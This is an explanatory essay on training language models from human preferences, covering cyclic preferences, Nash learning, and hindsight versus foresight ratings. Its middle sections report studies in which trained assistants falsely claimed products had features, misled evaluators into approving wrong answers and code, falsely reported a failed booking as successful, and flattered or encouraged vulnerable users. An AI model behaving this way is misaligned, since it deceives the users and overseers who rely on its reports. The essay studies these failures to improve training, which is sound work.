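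The test is more lenient than the Bradley–Terry model. If every item has one score and independent noise affects each choice, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the higher of those two win rates. If both rates are 70%, A must beat C at least 70% of the time, whereas Bradley–Terry requires 84.5%.

Chawla and colleagues estimated each item's place from its average win rate. They then fitted the best curve linking the gap between two items to the chance that one beats the other, and simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it. For nearly every model and task, the real choices broke the rule by more than the simulated ones, even when they looked at one wording and one order at a time. The size of the excess varied widely. The average shortfall was larger than noise would explain by about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on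 the accident dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

One proposal is that a model may contain several coherent rankings and draw on different ones for different choices. In most cases, a statistical model with up to five rankings predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as one with a single ranking. When it was fitted to people's pooled votes on the same accident dilemmas, the largest ranking accounted for 59% of choices and favored protecting children and pregnant women. Another accounted for 26% and favored protecting doctors and executives.

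The factual tasks suggest that not every extra ranking is a distinct set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. All three rankings are coherent, but they are wrong about Denver, which is the country's 19th-largest city.

Several rankings can't fully explain the rule-breaking either. The statistical model found only one ranking in Gemma 4 31B's answers to the accident dilemmas, yet those answers still broke the rule more often than noise can explain. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared across related items could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence that the models contain separate rankings.

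### Coherent people and a cyclic majority

Human annotators normally rank options differently because they want different things. Their pooled choices can form a cycle even if each annotator's own choices are coherent, as with the three annotators who ranked A, B and C in different orders. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same pattern with colours.

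| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red | Green | Blue |
| Second choice | Blue | Red | Green |
| Third choice | Green | Blue | Red |

Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. Each person's choices are consistent, so there is no unreliable annotator to remove. Removing Carla would end the cycle, but so would removing Ana or Bob, and the result would depend on a different pair of people's preferences in each case.

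If three people each picked one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, their majority preferences would form a cycle 5.6% of the time, which is higher than the rate measured for GPT-4o. Cycles in pooled labels therefore don't show that any annotator contradicted themselves.

A single score also causes problems when the preferences contain no cycle. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. A majority prefers blue to each of the other colours. But red wins 70% of its comparisons, because everyone prefers it to green, while blue wins 60%. A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison gives red the highest score. If we remove green, which is nobody's first choice, blue scores highest.

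Whether blue is the better answer is debatable, because two of the five people rank it last and nobody ranks red last. The example shows that pooling coherent preferences requires choosing a rule for settling disagreements. A developer who fits a single score has chosen one, perhaps without noticing.

### Training without a single score

One alternative is to use the win rates directly. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, training resembles a game between two policies. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and the winner is the policy whose answer people prefer. If π(a) is the probability that the first policy gives answer a, and π′(b) the probability that its opponent gives answer b, the first policy's win rate is the sum, over all pairs of answers, of

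π(a) × P(a beats b) × π′(b)

Training is designed to maximize a policy's lowest win rate against any opponent. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own.

Given the preferences of Ana, Bob and Carla, a policy that always says "red" wins only a third of its comparisons against one that always says "green". A policy that says each colour a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, counting identical answers as half a win, and no policy can guarantee more.

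Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this solution is the same as a voting rule called a maximal lottery, as long as people who are indifferent between two answers pick each with equal probability. A maximal lottery assigns each option a probability such that no other set of probabilities would beat it in a majority vote. If one option beats every other, it gets a probability of 1, so the group of five gets blue whether or not green is on the list.

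In a cycle, the probabilities depend on the sizes of the majorities. Suppose red beats blue 60% of the time, blue beats green 70%, and green beats red 80%, so the winning margins are 20, 40 and 60 points. Each colour's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives red a third, blue a half and green a sixth. Blue gets the highest probability because red, the only colour that beats it, does so narrowly.

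To test this, the researchers trained copies of a small Gemma model on 2,048 artificial comparisons of colours. When trained on the preferences of the group of five, the model said "red" almost every time after ordinary training with a reward model, but "blue" after a self-play method related to Nash learning. When trained on the cyclic preferences, it gave each colour about a third of the time after self-play, while ordinary training settled on green by chance. These toy experiments, with only three possible answers, confirm the theory but provide little evidence of how often the difference matters in a real assistant.

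A less radical approach keeps the score and adds a correction. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, calculate the log-odds that A beats B as

r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B)

where r is an ordinary reward score and c is a term that changes sign when the answers swap places. With equal scores and a c of 0.85 for A against B, B against C, and C against A, each answer beats the next 70% of the time, which no set of scores alone could reproduce. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, this improved a two-billion-parameter Gemma model by 1.23%. The gain is small, and a more flexible formula might produce it even if people's preferences contained few cycles.

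All these methods weaken the coherence requirement. They allow cycles and, except for the score that Huang and colleagues keep, don't need win rates to fit a common scale. But they still need win rates that reflect what annotators think of the answers. If annotators favour whichever answer comes first, Maura-Rivero and colleagues' result fails unless developers randomise the order. If annotators have no opinion and choose at random, every win rate is 50% and the methods can't learn anything from the data.

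A lottery is also fairer for some questions than for others. When people disagree about colours, varying the answer satisfies each taste some of the time. But when majorities rank three treatments for an illness in a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, at least one majority must be wrong about which treatment works better, and choosing at random doesn't show which. A clear majority doesn't help either if it is mistaken. If two-thirds of annotators believe that antibiotics cure colds, the maximal lottery will select antibiotics every time.

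## What training on ratings given before the outcome does

An annotator who believes in antibiotics probably held that belief before she read the answer. But she can also pick up false beliefs from the answer, and a system trained on her ratings can learn to write answers that create them. People who want outcome evidence therefore expect training to multiply the errors already in foresight ratings, because it rewards whatever makes an answer sound promising.

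Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this by training the same language models on foresight ratings and on hindsight ratings. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows raters a simulated consequence before asking for a judgement.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define a user's utility as the total of the rewards she receives after the conversation ends, with later rewards counting for less. A rater who has seen only the conversation has to guess that total. Her guess is the foresight value,

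b(s₁) × U(s₁) + b(s₂) × U(s₂) + …

where each s is a way the world might be, U(s) is the utility the user can expect if it is that way, and b(s) is how likely the rater thinks it is after the conversation. The hindsight value uses the same utilities but replaces b(s) with a probability P(s) from a simulator. Lang and colleagues' raters misjudged what an assistant had already done, whereas these raters misjudge what will happen next.

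Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the one she is considering lacks it. She gains 1 point by buying a suitable set, loses 1 by buying an unsuitable one, and scores 0 if she buys nothing. The assistant falsely tells her the set has 8K, and she is 90% convinced. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. An honest answer would lead her to buy nothing, which is worth 0, so the lie gets the higher foresight rating.

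Suppose a simulator gets the resolution wrong 20% of the time. On average, it values the purchase at 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so hindsight ratings favour the honest answer. A more persuasive lie would push the foresight value towards 1 but leave the −0.6 unchanged. A flawed simulator can still help because its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the shopper, so the assistant can't earn a better rating by raising her hopes.

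The argument holds only if the simulator doesn't treat the assistant's claims as evidence, since otherwise the assistant could mislead it too. The simulator must also be right often enough, because one that was wrong about the resolution more than half the time would favour the lie. Even a fairly accurate simulator might consistently overrate one brand. The assistant couldn't increase that error, but training could teach the assistant to steer shoppers towards the brand.

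Liang and colleagues also prove a result about consequences that arrive late. If a rater sees only the first N steps of what follows two answers, the difference in value that she sees is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount applied at each step, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the possible error is about 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The theorem concerns only where the preview stops. It doesn't limit the harm from a simulator that gets the steps themselves wrong.

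### Three simulated advisers

The experiments used three kinds of adviser: a shop assistant, a restaurant guide and an adviser on online courses. In each conversation, a customer had to choose one of three options or take none. Each option had a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or whether a restaurant made its own pasta. The adviser could see the features, though the listing sometimes left one unspecified. The customer could learn about the features only by asking.

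Liang and colleagues scored the customer's decision as follows:

- 0 if she chose nothing
- −1 if her choice lacked the feature she required
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid

In one example, a customer needs a television that plays 3D films, and the two suitable sets cost $1,475 and $1,807. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores about 0.82.

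A 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as the customer, the rater and the simulator. For foresight ratings, it read conversations with two shops and picked the more satisfactory service. For hindsight ratings, it made the same comparison after receiving information about how the purchase had turned out. In partial hindsight, this information covered only the item the customer had bought. Each setting supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

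The table gives results for a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 shop assistant after reinforcement learning. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, large model as simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, assistant's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked what they needed. They were almost perfectly satisfied when they bought it. The small simulator gave most of the benefit of the large one even though it predicted outcomes less accurately, which is consistent with the argument about independent mistakes. DPO on foresight ratings did somewhat less damage, with a utility of −0.51. In the restaurant and course settings, foresight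 training again raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight training raised utility.

The effects spread a little beyond shopping. On a group of tests for invented facts, a Llama 3 model averaged 0.44 before any training in the shop, 0.43 after foresight training and 0.50 after hindsight training.

### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use the shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the assistant about the feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. Half used a Llama 3 model trained on foresight ratings and half used one trained on partial hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

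| | Trained on foresight ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who compared the two assistants by their immediate ratings would have found them equally good. Among people who used the foresight-trained assistant, these ratings did not correlate significantly with utility. They did among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, presumably because the answers those people liked were usually true.

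The study had only ten shopping scenarios, and the assistants' replies were written in advance, so participants in the same scenario read much the same text. This means the comparison includes fewer distinct conversations than the 200 participants would suggest. But the hindsight-trained assistant did consistently better across the scenarios, and the gap in regret was large.

### How far the shop resembles real advice

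People tested the assistants, but a language model supplied every preference used to train them. Liang and colleagues compared its choices with people's in ten scenarios, with 30 people voting on each, and the model matched the majority in all ten. That is encouraging, but a model that matched the majority only 74% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting the same result.

Nobody in the study spent their own money or took a television home. The experimenters assigned the requirement and deducted a full point if the product missed it, however good the product was otherwise. Someone shopping for herself might discover that she doesn't care about 8K. Participants' later ratings favoured the same assistant as the utility scores, but they gave those ratings just after hearing whether the product met the requirement.

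Luck also played no part in the outcome, because a television either had the feature or lacked it. A bad result was therefore good evidence of bad advice. Hindsight ratings of medical or financial advice could suffer from the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, but the shop example can't show whether they do.

Partial hindsight also left the assistant a way to mislead. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained assistant recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one and didn't mention a suitable model at $770. The customer would learn that her dishwasher had the racks and be content. To penalise the omission, the rater would need to know about the products she didn't buy.

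### What the trained models claimed

Foresight training might have made the assistant worse at identifying the products' features, or it might have made the assistant misreport features it could still identify. To find out which, Liang, Hu and colleagues examined the same trained models in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. They recorded how often a Llama 3 assistant said that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

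| What the assistant's information showed | Before foresight training | After foresight training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

They also estimated the model's "beliefs" from the probability it gave each answer to multiple-choice questions. These beliefs changed much less than the claims did, and the trained model often asserted features it rated unlikely. Training seems to have weakened the link between the model's information and its statements more than it damaged the information. The paper explains the earlier result, but it is not a replication, since many of the same researchers studied the same models.

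Independent work found similar but much smaller effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write pairs of sales pitches for real product descriptions. Twenty simulated customers chose between each pair, and the researchers trained the models on the winning pitches. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60% for a Llama model, and from 0.91% to as much as 1.43% for a Qwen model. El and Zou report these changes as relative increases of 14% and 57%, but the Llama increase amounts to about three more misleading pitches across their 1,024 test products. When real people compared pitches, they chose the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 cases.

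El and Zou also trained models to win votes and to attract attention on social media. Disinformation usually rose, though it fell in the Llama model's social media posts. Their results probably differ from Liang and colleagues' partly because the customer in the artificial shop asks about a single decisive feature, so a false "yes" nearly always helps, while a sales pitch can win by being better written.

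### Evaluators misled by trained models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which predates the paper on ICM, found that training could make mistakes harder for people to notice. Its experiments used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to read it and run their own tests.

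| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors when judging the trained model. The programmers spent slightly longer on its work and wrote slightly more tests, so the errors didn't come from carelessness. When the models were trained on the correct answers instead, they did improve, and they misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, so the fault lay mainly in the reward.

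In the programming experiment, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark, which imitated how evaluators check code. The result is therefore not really about foresight ratings. A weak outcome check did much the same damage as human approval. The reading task did not involve predicting the future either, because the answer was in the passage. An output could satisfy any of the three rewards without being correct.

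### Training on users' thumbs

A chatbot company can get free ratings from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated training on these clicks in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used KTO, the method that learns from separate good and bad labels, and had language models play the users.

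In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to give a thumbs-down when they heard about the error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users talked about temptations such as drugs or violence, and some rewarded the assistant for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did so, the assistant learned to recognise them from details of their background and encourage them, while still giving everyone else ordinary advice.

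That pattern is hard to detect from an average. In most cases, the trained models scored about the same as before on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, and with 2% of users affected there was no difference. Mixing in conventional safety data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the problem. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

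One of the tasks also shows how hindsight ratings can mislead. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it reported a pleasant experience before giving their rating. The assistant learned to leave out the risks. These users had seen only the first consequence, as in Liang and colleagues' formula with a small N. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and they ran no experiments with real users, partly for ethical reasons. Their results establish what training can find when such feedback exists, but not how many real users give it.

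### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case from a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

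The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements that separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. The case is consistent with what Williams and colleagues simulated, but it doesn't establish that the clicks caused the flattery.

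The account is clearer about why OpenAI's checks failed. The company's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It now says this was the wrong call. The trial had much the same weakness as the immediate ratings in Liang and colleagues' shop, because it recorded whether people liked the answers but not what the answers led them to do.

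OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction would be closer to outcome evidence than short-term feedback is, though a user can remain pleased with advice that harmed her.

### Asking users again after they have acted

A developer could learn how judgements change by asking the same people twice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, propose collecting preferences this way and built a browser extension to do it. The extension prompts a user to rate a chatbot's answer right away. If she later opens an email on a similar subject, such as a hotel confirmation after a chat about travel, it shows her the old conversation and prompts her to reconsider her rating. She can also share what she browsed in between.

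In a two-week study, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust changed between ratings in 40 of the 71 conversations and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant had told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, and then learned that the policy had been repealed. More than two-thirds of the conversations collected were about homework.

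The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among the five qualities the researchers tested (p = 0.045). Five independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 21% of the time by chance. All 29 changes in the clarity ratings were downward, yet their p-value was 0.068, which suggests that the tests compared people's averages and so had a sample of at most eight.

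Gebreegziabher and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. It is evidence that developers can collect delayed ratings in daily life, but the researchers did not train a model on them, so the study doesn't test whether doing so would lead to better advice. They also did not measure whether the advice users received had worked. A matching email doesn't prove that the user followed the advice, and the researchers accept that some revisions may reflect hindsight bias. Repeated questioning may also have made people more critical, as one participant said it had.

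### Whether incoherence caused these failures

All of these failures can happen even when raters are coherent. A rater in the artificial shop who believes what both assistants say will prefer the one that seems to offer the right product at the lowest price. If she always applies this rule, a filter that removes contradictions will keep all her labels. Some real labels were no doubt inconsistent, but random errors would only have weakened the training signal, not pushed it so strongly towards false claims.

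A rater whose ratings conflict before and after she sees the outcome isn't contradicting herself, because she has learned something new. A developer who still wanted to count the conflict as incoherence would have to show her the outcome to detect it, so this version of the filter already requires outcome evidence.

Checking whether evaluators agreed with one another wouldn't have worked much better. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, two evaluators' judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but 0.49 with the truth. Keeping only the programs on which evaluators agreed would have removed some noise but kept the mistakes they shared. After training, the consistency of an argument also became a worse guide to whether its answer was right. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its errors. The trained model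 argued for wrong answers more consistently.

A filter might have helped with the 2% of users who rewarded encouragement of drug use, since most users punished it. But the developer would have to treat conversations with different people as the same question to find that disagreement, and would then also delete differences of taste she wanted to keep. A filter would have found no disagreement in the booking task, because none of the users could see that the booking had failed.

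A pretrained model's judgement looks more promising, at least in the shop example. The assistant had the product information and, according to *Machine Bullshit*, still largely registered it after training. A developer could ask a model whether each claim fits that information and label the pairs accordingly, which would probably catch most of the invented features. Like ICM, this method takes labels from a model, but the labels would be right because the product information is right, so it amounts to checking answers against a source. It would not work for predicting whether the user would enjoy her television, because no product information could settle that.

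Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, users in its trial liked the model, but some of its testers had doubts. The company mistakenly sided with the users. A rule to investigate whenever two sources of judgement disagree would have flagged the release, but it would not have shown which group was right.

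## How each requirement would change the training pipeline

A developer who wants to avoid a mistake like OpenAI's has to decide long before release what evidence to collect. For example, suppose a student tells an assistant that she has $900, edits video and carries her computer to class every day. One answer recommends a thin laptop and praises its screen. The other recommends a heavier one with a faster graphics chip. The developer can afford to collect 10,000 comparisons of answers to requests like this.

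The developer would ordinarily buy labels from a data company. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, that delivers them in weekly batches over six weeks. The developer uses the early batches to refine the instructions and expects to discard more of that data than of the later batches. She hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. The answers being labeled should come from the current model or a close relative, because labels on other models' answers are less useful for training it.

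The table shows what she would do differently if she required coherence, outcome evidence or a mixture of the two.

| Stage | Coherence | Outcome evidence | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Repeated pairs, reworded requests, and sets of three answers compared in every pairing | Requests from people about to buy, with answers that recommend different laptops | Ordinary pairs, plus a random sample of buyers to follow up |
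| Who judges, and when | Annotators, on reading the answers, sometimes twice | Buyers, after weeks of use, or software that checks specifications | Annotators on reading, and sampled buyers later |
| Records kept | Choice, annotator, date, wording and order on the screen | Answer shown, whether the buyer followed it, and what happened | Both kinds of label for each sampled request |
| Data discarded | Labels from annotators who often contradict themselves | Comparisons without an outcome | Very little, though unreliable labels count for less |
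| Fitting the reward model | Bradley–Terry, with more weight on consistent annotators | Bradley–Terry, with an allowance for luck | Bradley–Terry on all labels, corrected for the bias found in the sample |
| Measure of success | Few contradictions, and accurate prediction of withheld choices | Fewer returns and more suitable purchases among new buyers | Outcomes that the developer kept out of training |

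### Looking for contradictions

In an ordinary dataset, 10,000 comparisons can cover 10,000 requests. To test coherence, the developer might use 1,000 comparisons to repeat earlier pairs, 1,000 to reword earlier requests, and 3,000 to compare every pair among three answers to each of 1,000 new requests. That leaves 5,000 ordinary comparisons, so the dataset covers only 6,000 requests.

The same annotator should see each repeated pair again several days later, with the answers in the opposite order. If she always picks the answer on the left, she will contradict herself every time. If the pair returns too soon, she may remember her earlier choice and seem more consistent than she is.

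Rewording needs more care because it can change the request. Changing "I edit video" to "I cut short films" should make no difference, but changing "I have $900" to "I'd like to spend about $900" might make a $950 laptop acceptable. A second person should check that each new version describes the same need, so that the test doesn't penalise annotators for reading closely.

Sets of three answers can expose cycles, but they are a poor way to identify careless annotators. Suppose 50 annotators share the work, so that each judges 20 such sets and 20 repeated pairs. Suppose also that careful annotators make mistakes on 10% of their choices and careless ones choose at random. If the developer drops everyone with three or more cycles, she loses about 27% of the careful annotators and keeps 9% of the careless ones. Repeated pairs work better because the two groups differ more in how often they contradict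 themselves than in how often they produce cycles. Keeping everyone who repeats at least 14 of 20 choices misclassifies only 5% or 6% of each group. The sets of three are still useful for testing whether a single score per answer can fit the choices.

Instead of dropping people, the developer can give some labels less weight. Suppose answer A should beat B with probability ½ + d, where d is small, and an annotator reports the opposite of her real preference with probability e. She then picks A with probability

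½ + (1 − 2e)d

When an annotator slips with probability e, the signal d shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size, but the chance variation in a single choice stays almost the same. The number of labels needed to detect a signal is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so each of her labels provides (1 − 2e)² as much information as a clean one. That is 64% for an annotator who slips 10% of the time and 4% for one who slips 40% of the time.

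These weights measure only how consistent an annotator's choices are. Someone who thinks thin laptops are always better will rarely contradict herself, so her labels get nearly full weight. In Ghafouri and colleagues' simulation, selecting the more consistent annotators changed some verdicts, but nobody knew which were right. The developer's measures of success have the same weakness. If most annotators share a false belief about thin laptops, a reward model that copies it will predict their withheld choices very well.

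### Teaching annotators to follow a formula

The developer could also try to prevent inconsistency by training the annotators. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a van driving through a grid world. The van lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared short stretches of driving.

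The researchers tried to make people's choices follow either the summed-reward model or the regret model, which compares each move with the best one available. In one experiment, they displayed the relevant figure, summed reward or regret, beside each path. In another, they taught people to calculate that figure and gave them practice with feedback. In a variant of this experiment, they then moved people to a different game with a spaceship. In the last experiment, they changed only the question, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage the summed-reward model, or which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage the regret model.

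The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each formula, for people left alone and for people influenced towards it.

| What the researchers did | Summed reward, left alone | Summed reward, influenced | Regret, left alone | Regret, influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figures | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Trained people | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Trained people, then changed the game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
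| Changed the question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

People can learn to follow a formula without their choices becoming better training data. The researchers could test this because they had set the scoring rules. They inferred a reward function from each set of choices and checked whether it led to good driving. Displaying the figures helped with both formulas, and training people in regret also helped. Training people in summed reward raised agreement with the formula by 22 points, but the reward functions inferred from their choices led to good driving less often than those inferred from untrained people's choices.

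The researchers blame a limitation of the summed-reward model. If we add five points to every move, two paths of equal length gain the same total, so comparing them cannot reveal the change. But an agent that earns points for every move may score higher by driving around forever than by reaching the destination. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the destination early, the results improved.

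The trained participants also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. On a seven-point scale, the average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for summed reward. Training in regret mostly helped people apply a standard they already accepted, so it probably improved the data. The summed-reward training told people to ignore where the van was heading, which many of them thought mattered, so that their answers would fit the mathematics. That can still be legitimate, just as a survey can ask people who think in miles to give distances in kilometres. A developer who knows which rule people followed can work back to what they value, provided the comparisons contain the information that the formula requires.

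The researchers excluded 19 of the 49 people in the training experiment for failing checks of attention or understanding, which left only ten in each group. They excluded nine of 19 people from the untrained group but only one of 11 from the regret group, so those who remained may have differed in more than their training.

Asking about the decision also didn't make people set luck aside. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, this question lowered agreement with the regret model from 65.9% to 61.2%, although the drop may be due to chance. Asking people which path they would prefer to start with moved their choices towards the regret model, but by accident.

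Nobody has a scoring rule for laptop advice, so the developer could check whether training had helped only by finding out which laptops suited their buyers. If she taught annotators to prefer whichever answer lists more specifications, the cycles would almost disappear, but the advice might get worse. She would do better to ask annotators a more precise question, such as which laptop would suit a student who has $900 and edits video, instead of which answer people prefer.

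### Following the buyers

Since the student will probably buy only one laptop, the developer can show each buyer one of the two answers at random and compare the results for similar buyers. The two answers should recommend different laptops, or most outcomes would be the same.

Buyers also read reviews, ask friends and wait for sales. One participant in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study checked a chatbot's travel suggestions against Google Maps and a hotel-points app, and another followed only part of an itinerary. Random assignment balances these influences, on average, between the two answers, but they still reduce the measured effect of the advice. Suppose 90% of people who follow the good advice get a suitable laptop, compared with 60% of those who follow the bad advice and 75% of those who ignore the advice they get. The gap is 30 points if everyone follows the advice but only 10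 points (80% against 70%) if a third do, and the developer then needs about ten times as many buyers to detect it.

The comparison also has to include people who ignored the advice. A persuasive answer may win over hesitant buyers who would have ignored a plainer one, so counting only those who followed each answer would mean comparing different kinds of people.

Some outcomes take longer to appear than others. A six-week contract is long enough to record returns made within 30 days if people buy early, but not a battery failure after a year. By then the assistant will be writing different answers, so labels on the old ones will be less useful, though the facts behind them may stay useful for longer. If several buyers report that a laptop overheats when it exports video, the developer can check whether new answers recommend it for that use without waiting for anyone else to buy it.

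Follow-up questions to the buyer should cover what happened: whether she bought the laptop, whether it runs her editing software, and whether she returned it. They should also cover how she feels, because only she can judge whether the extra speed was worth the extra weight.

Knowing when to ask for a new rating is harder. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' browser extension matches an email to an earlier chat by dividing the number of distinct words the two share by the number that appear in either. It asks for a new rating if the result is above 0.5. But if a receipt contains 80 distinct words and the chat contains 300, the result can't exceed 80/300, or about 0.27, even if every word in the receipt also appears in the chat. The rule would miss many ordinary receipts. The extension also missed conversations that people had in mobile apps.

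Follow-ups also cost money. The eight participants could earn up to $100 each, and the study collected 71 follow-up ratings, so each rating may have cost as much as $11 in participant payments alone.

Even with payment, only 39% of the recorded conversations received a second rating. Missing answers can distort the results if disappointed buyers are more likely to reply. Suppose 400 of 1,000 buyers get an unsuitable laptop, and half of them reply, compared with a fifth of the others. The developer receives 200 complaints and 120 favourable reports, so the failure rate appears to be 62.5% when it is 40%. Counting each complaint twice and each favourable report five times would correct this, but she would have to follow up with a random sample of the buyers who had not replied to learn those reply rates.

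Some people will refuse to share what they bought or which sites they visited, which creates more gaps. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' extension kept the browsing record on the user's own computer. At each follow-up, it asked permission to share only the relevant sites visited between the chat and the email. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual addresses. The laptop developer could avoid most of the problem by collecting only the answers to her three questions.

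Automatic checks need no personal data. A program can look up whether a laptop costs less than $900, is in stock and has enough memory for the student's software. Lambert describes how developers can produce preference pairs for such checks by giving a model the same request with and without a constraint. The laptop recommended without the $900 limit will often cost more, but the developer should still check its price, since it may be under the limit by chance.

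A simulated purchase can cover details that a specification sheet omits, such as how long a typical video takes to export. The simulation should include both laptops, because raters in Liang and colleagues' shop who saw only the purchased item could not tell when the assistant had left out a cheaper one.

### An illustrative budget

In this invented example, the developer starts with 10,000 comparisons, of which 30% yield an outcome. Chance flips 20% of the resulting labels, as when a well-chosen laptop arrives with a faulty battery. The factor already used for annotators' slips is (1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 0.36, so these 3,000 labels carry about as much information on weak preferences as 1,080 clean ones. The factor falls to about 0.17 for a strong preference, such as one where the better answer should win 90% of the time.

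Immediate ratings would give her all 10,000 labels. Suppose the thin laptop is the better recommendation 45% of the time, but annotators choose it 55% of the time because thin laptops sound attractive. With 10,000 ratings, her estimate of how often it is better will nearly always fall between 54% and 56%. With 100,000, the estimate will be even closer to 55%, so the extra ratings won't correct the error. The outcome labels, once she allows for the flips, will usually give an estimate between 42% and 48%. This range is wider, but it is below 50%, so she would correctly conclude that the other laptop is the better recommendation more often.

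Cheaper labels, such as those from AI models, can have large biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models used to judge answers preferred the more structured of two answers 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Their preferences diverged from people's in more than half of the tests involving vague answers or jargon. A developer who collected more labels from the same models would only measure these biases more precisely.

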